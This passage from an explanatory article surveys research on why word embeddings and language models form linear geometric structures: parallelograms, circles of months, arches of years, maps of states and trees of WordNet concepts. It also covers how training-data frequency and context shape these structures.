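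Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a small part of the training problem, with one concept, two contexts and a simpler loss than cross-entropy. The result about contexts also requires starting vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. But in simulations of the full problem with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between steps for the same concept was at least 0.97, even though the concepts depended on each other in random ways. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, the step from French to Spanish sentences was more similar to related steps between words than to unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

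The two explanations rest on different assumptions. Korchinski and colleagues assume that attributes affect co-occurrence almost independently, in which case any method that keeps the largest patterns in the PMI table produces parallelograms. Jiang and colleagues allow concepts to depend on each other, but their second argument requires contexts that completely rule out some words, and enough training for the steps to approach their final direction. It also covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. Steering sentiment in language models often works best in the middle layers, which neither explanation covers.

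### How parallel the steps become

Steps in real networks are usually only roughly parallel, and how parallel they are can change during training. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved for this change exactly in a simple network that processes red and blue squares and circles. They measured the cosine between the step from red circle to red square and the step from blue circle to blue square.

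This cosine depends on the eigenvalues of two patterns in the Gram matrix. The shape pattern is +1 for squares and −1 for circles. The interaction pattern is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two, like the combined pattern in the table of ratios. The cosine is

(shape eigenvalue − interaction eigenvalue) / (shape eigenvalue + interaction eigenvalue)

In the table of ratios for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, the eigenvalues for gender and the combined pattern are 0.8 and 0.48, so the cosine between the two gender steps is (0.8 − 0.48)/(0.8 + 0.48) = 0.25. In the PMI table, the combined pattern's eigenvalue is zero, so the cosine is 1.

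The network has two layers, no nonlinearities and a squared-error loss, and its last layer is always the best possible one for the current embeddings. The eigenvalue λ of each pattern then grows according to

dλ/dt = 2γxyλ / (1 + γλ)²

Here x and y are the strengths of the pattern in the inputs and in the targets, and γ is larger when the penalty on the last layer is weaker. While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. If xy is larger for the shape pattern than for the interaction pattern, the shape pattern grows faster and the steps become more parallel. Later its growth slows and the interaction pattern partly catches up, so the cosine between the steps can fall again. Smaller starting weights lengthen the exponential phase and raise the cosine's peak.

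In the end, λ² grows in proportion to xy. The final cosine is therefore

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the strength of the interaction pattern divided by that of the shape pattern, in the inputs and the targets. If the interaction is half as strong as shape in both, the final cosine is only 1/3. If either contains no interaction, it is 1. This happens when the network has one output for shape and another for colour, so the targets contain no interaction.

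A deep convolutional network trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes showed a similar rise and fall, and its cosine levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also found that greater depth makes the steps more parallel in linear networks, and proved that two common nonlinearities make them less parallel. Removing nonlinearities from the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 made the steps more parallel, as predicted.

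The cosine between the steps matters for the measurement sense of linearity because, when it is low, a classifier trained to recognise shapes on red objects may fail on blue ones. If the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed and its error rate on blue objects is 2.3% when the steps are parallel, that rate rises to about 16% when the cosine is 0.5.

### Months on a circle

Months form a repeating sequence, so a model with yes-or-no attributes doesn't fit them. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. They measure this with M*, a matrix closely related to PMI. Its leading eigenvectors give word2vec's embeddings.

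A smaller example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose M* is 0.8 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| **spring** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **summer** | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **autumn** | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

The table is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. The pattern that contrasts winter with summer, (1, 0, −1, 0), and the pattern that contrasts spring with autumn, (0, 1, 0, −1), both have eigenvalue 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The other two patterns both have eigenvalue 0.4. Using the first two patterns as coordinates puts winter at (0.77, 0), spring at (0, 0.77), summer at (−0.77, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.77), evenly spaced around a circle.

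For any number of evenly spaced points on a cycle, the patterns are cosines and sines. Let C(Δ) be the entry for two items separated by Δ. Multiplying the table by a cosine pattern gives, for the item at position x,

sum over Δ of C(Δ) cos(k(x + Δ)) = cos(kx) × [sum over Δ of C(Δ) cos(kΔ)]

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for equal intervals forwards and backwards. The result is the original cosine times a number that doesn't depend on x, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The matching sine has the same eigenvalue, so together they place the items on a circle.

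On Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months fall roughly exponentially with the interval, as exp(−interval/σ), once we add up the contributions of earlier and later years. If the year has length 2, patterns that repeat n times a year have k = πn. In the limit of many evenly spaced points, and up to a common factor, the amplitude of these patterns in the embeddings is

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

At σ = 1, each contribution falls by a factor of e over six months. The amplitudes are 0.43 for the yearly pattern, 0.22 for the half-yearly one and 0.15 for the one that repeats three times a year. A plot of the two largest components shows a circle. Adding a third component bends the circle into a saddle, because the half-yearly pattern is about half as large as the yearly one. If co-occurrence falls off much faster, with σ = 0.1, the half-yearly amplitude is 89% of the yearly one and the loop is much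 more crumpled.

Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings from Wikipedia and inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The formula doesn't fit how often a month co-occurs with itself, but changing all these diagonal entries by the same amount shifts every eigenvalue equally, so the patterns stay in the same order. The derivation also assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues. The real table has many, so the theory predicts the relative sizes of the patterns but usually not their absolute sizes.

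### Years and maps

Historical years also co-occur more often when they are close together, but they don't loop from 2020 back to 1700. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, the patterns are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. When the full range of years has length 2 and σ = 1, the first two patterns are sin(2.03x) and cos(3.29x), apart from centring and scaling. Plotted against each other, they form an open arch. Adding more patterns gives the curve ripples, which other researchers had seen in language models.

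In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, probably because so many articles discuss them. In Gemma 2 2B, the representations of years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unexpectedly similar because the model processes each digit as a separate token.

Places vary in two directions and are irregularly spaced, so there is no exact formula for their eigenvectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance and calculated the eigenvectors numerically. The largest patterns vary slowly across the map. Word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B had similar patterns. The comparison leaves out Gemma's largest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

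These wave-like patterns explain why a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude from embeddings that lie on a curve. A Fourier series expresses any position x on a line as a sum of sines. In the simplest case, the first sine accounts for 61% of the variation in x, the first two for 76% and the first three for 83%. Karkada and colleagues prove that, with r components, the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for positions along a line and 1/√r for positions on a map. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for years and about four times as many for places. When probes were trained on half the years between 1900 and 2020, their error on the training data followed the predicted trend.

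### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends only on how months co-occur with each other. They set all the entries of M* between months to zero, as if months co-occurred exactly as often as expected by chance, then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them were close to the deleted values. The researchers left *May* out when finding the plane of the circle because the word has another meaning.

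Other words still provide the missing information. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, while *beach* and *hurricane* occur more often near *August*. Two winter months therefore have similar rows in the table even if they never occur together.

To make this precise, Karkada and colleagues suppose that each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ. At time t of the year, its probability is its average probability times 1 + g(t − tᵢ), where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two nearby words depend on each other only through the time of year, their probability ratio is

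1 + average over t of g(t − tᵢ) g(t − tⱼ)

How often two seasonal words co-occur depends only on the interval between their peaks. The symmetry that the theory assumed for the names of the months therefore follows from a shared hidden variable, the time of year. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the co-occurrences between months changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

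This works only if the embeddings are short. A short embedding keeps only the largest patterns in the table, which come from the seasonal vocabulary as a whole. An embedding that reproduced the whole table would also reproduce the zeros between months.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from only the 12 months and ten highly seasonal words, again without the co-occurrences between months, and recovered the correct order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, they did not recover the order. With more seasonal words, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so quadrupling them halved it. These experiments used word embeddings, and a language model trained on text with the same deletions could behave differently.

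Karkada and colleagues also combined the seasons with Korchinski and colleagues' yes-or-no attributes. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, PMI is the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part, whose patterns are at right angles. The same vocabulary can then contain both circles and parallelograms.

### Trees of concepts

Some concepts are special cases of others, as birds are of animals. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns by this relation. Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and that M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them.

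One of their examples is a tree of seven words. *Organism* branches into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. Their fitted formula for M* is 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance). It gives 0.57 for *plant* and *tree*, which are one link apart, and 0.01 for *tree* and *bird*, which are four links apart.

Swapping the branches below any word leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so we can choose eigenvectors that either have the same value for all words at a given level or contrast two branches. For these seven words, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 3.47, has the same sign everywhere. The contrast between plants and animals has the next largest, 2.71, and the contrasts between *flower* and *tree* and between *bird* and *fish* each have 1.80. Because these last two eigenvalues are equal, real embeddings may mix the two contrasts.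 Nava and Wyart prove that, in any tree with two branches at each split, the main contrast at a higher split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the main contrast at a lower split.

They tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words each. The leading patterns of word embeddings and of output vectors from Gemma 2B, another of Google's language models, matched the predicted patterns clearly better than they did when the words were shuffled.

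Park and colleagues had earlier argued that language models should represent *bird* as *animal* plus a step at right angles to it, because changing the kind of animal shouldn't change whether something is an animal. They found nearly right angles in real models. But Nava and Wyart found them too in embeddings built only from their co-occurrence formula, so this evidence doesn't show that models arrange concepts this way because it is useful. Lee and colleagues also explain that the comparison with random parents proves little, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

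Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that usefulness doesn't drive the geometry. Their results show that co-occurrence is enough to produce it in word embeddings, but they don't rule out that usefulness also influences it in language models.

### How often the facts appear in training

If co-occurrence produces linear structure, models should represent common relations more linearly than rare ones. Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), using factual relations such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with a matrix and a fixed vector that convert the subject's embedding into the answer's. They then used this map to edit the subject's embedding, for example to make a model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead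 of the trumpet.

The success rate of such edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers occurred together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the answers alone. The average success rate exceeded 90% for relations whose pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether the pairs reached this count early or late in training.

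A model can also state facts correctly without representing them in this way. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

The relationship is strong enough to estimate from a model how often an answer appears in its training data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a predictor to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's probabilities. Some errors were large. For a question about who Prince Harry's mother was, it estimated that Princess Diana appeared 131 times, but the true number was 27,094.

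These results need not contradict the deletion tests, in which word pairs that never occurred together still formed parallelograms and circles, because the two kinds of study measure different things. A model can learn from other words that *king* is male and *December* is in winter, but it may have to see France and Paris together to learn that one is the capital of the other. Merullo and colleagues observed existing models without changing their training data, so other differences between frequent and rare pairs may also have affected the results.

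### Meanings that depend on context

The theorems about circles and trees apply to word-embedding models, which give each word a single vector. Language models learn pairwise statistics early in training, which may be why the same shapes appear in them, but their embeddings also depend on context. For example, when Gemma 2 2B processes the word *May* alone, *May* lies away from the circle of months in every layer. After "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers.

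Context can also create directions that a table of word co-occurrences doesn't predict. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave language models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear". Switching the question from Alice to Bob shifted the model's embedding in a particular direction. Using other names barely changed that direction, but reversing the order of the facts reversed it. The models therefore represented the fact's position in the list rather than the person.

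Adding this shift to a question about a new list of four facts made the model answer with the fact at the chosen position 84% of the time in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Random shifts of the same length almost never did. Across checkpoints of OLMo-2, this organisation developed during training. The model's embeddings at first seemed to depend on the person named in the question, but by 42 billion tokens they depended on the order of the facts.
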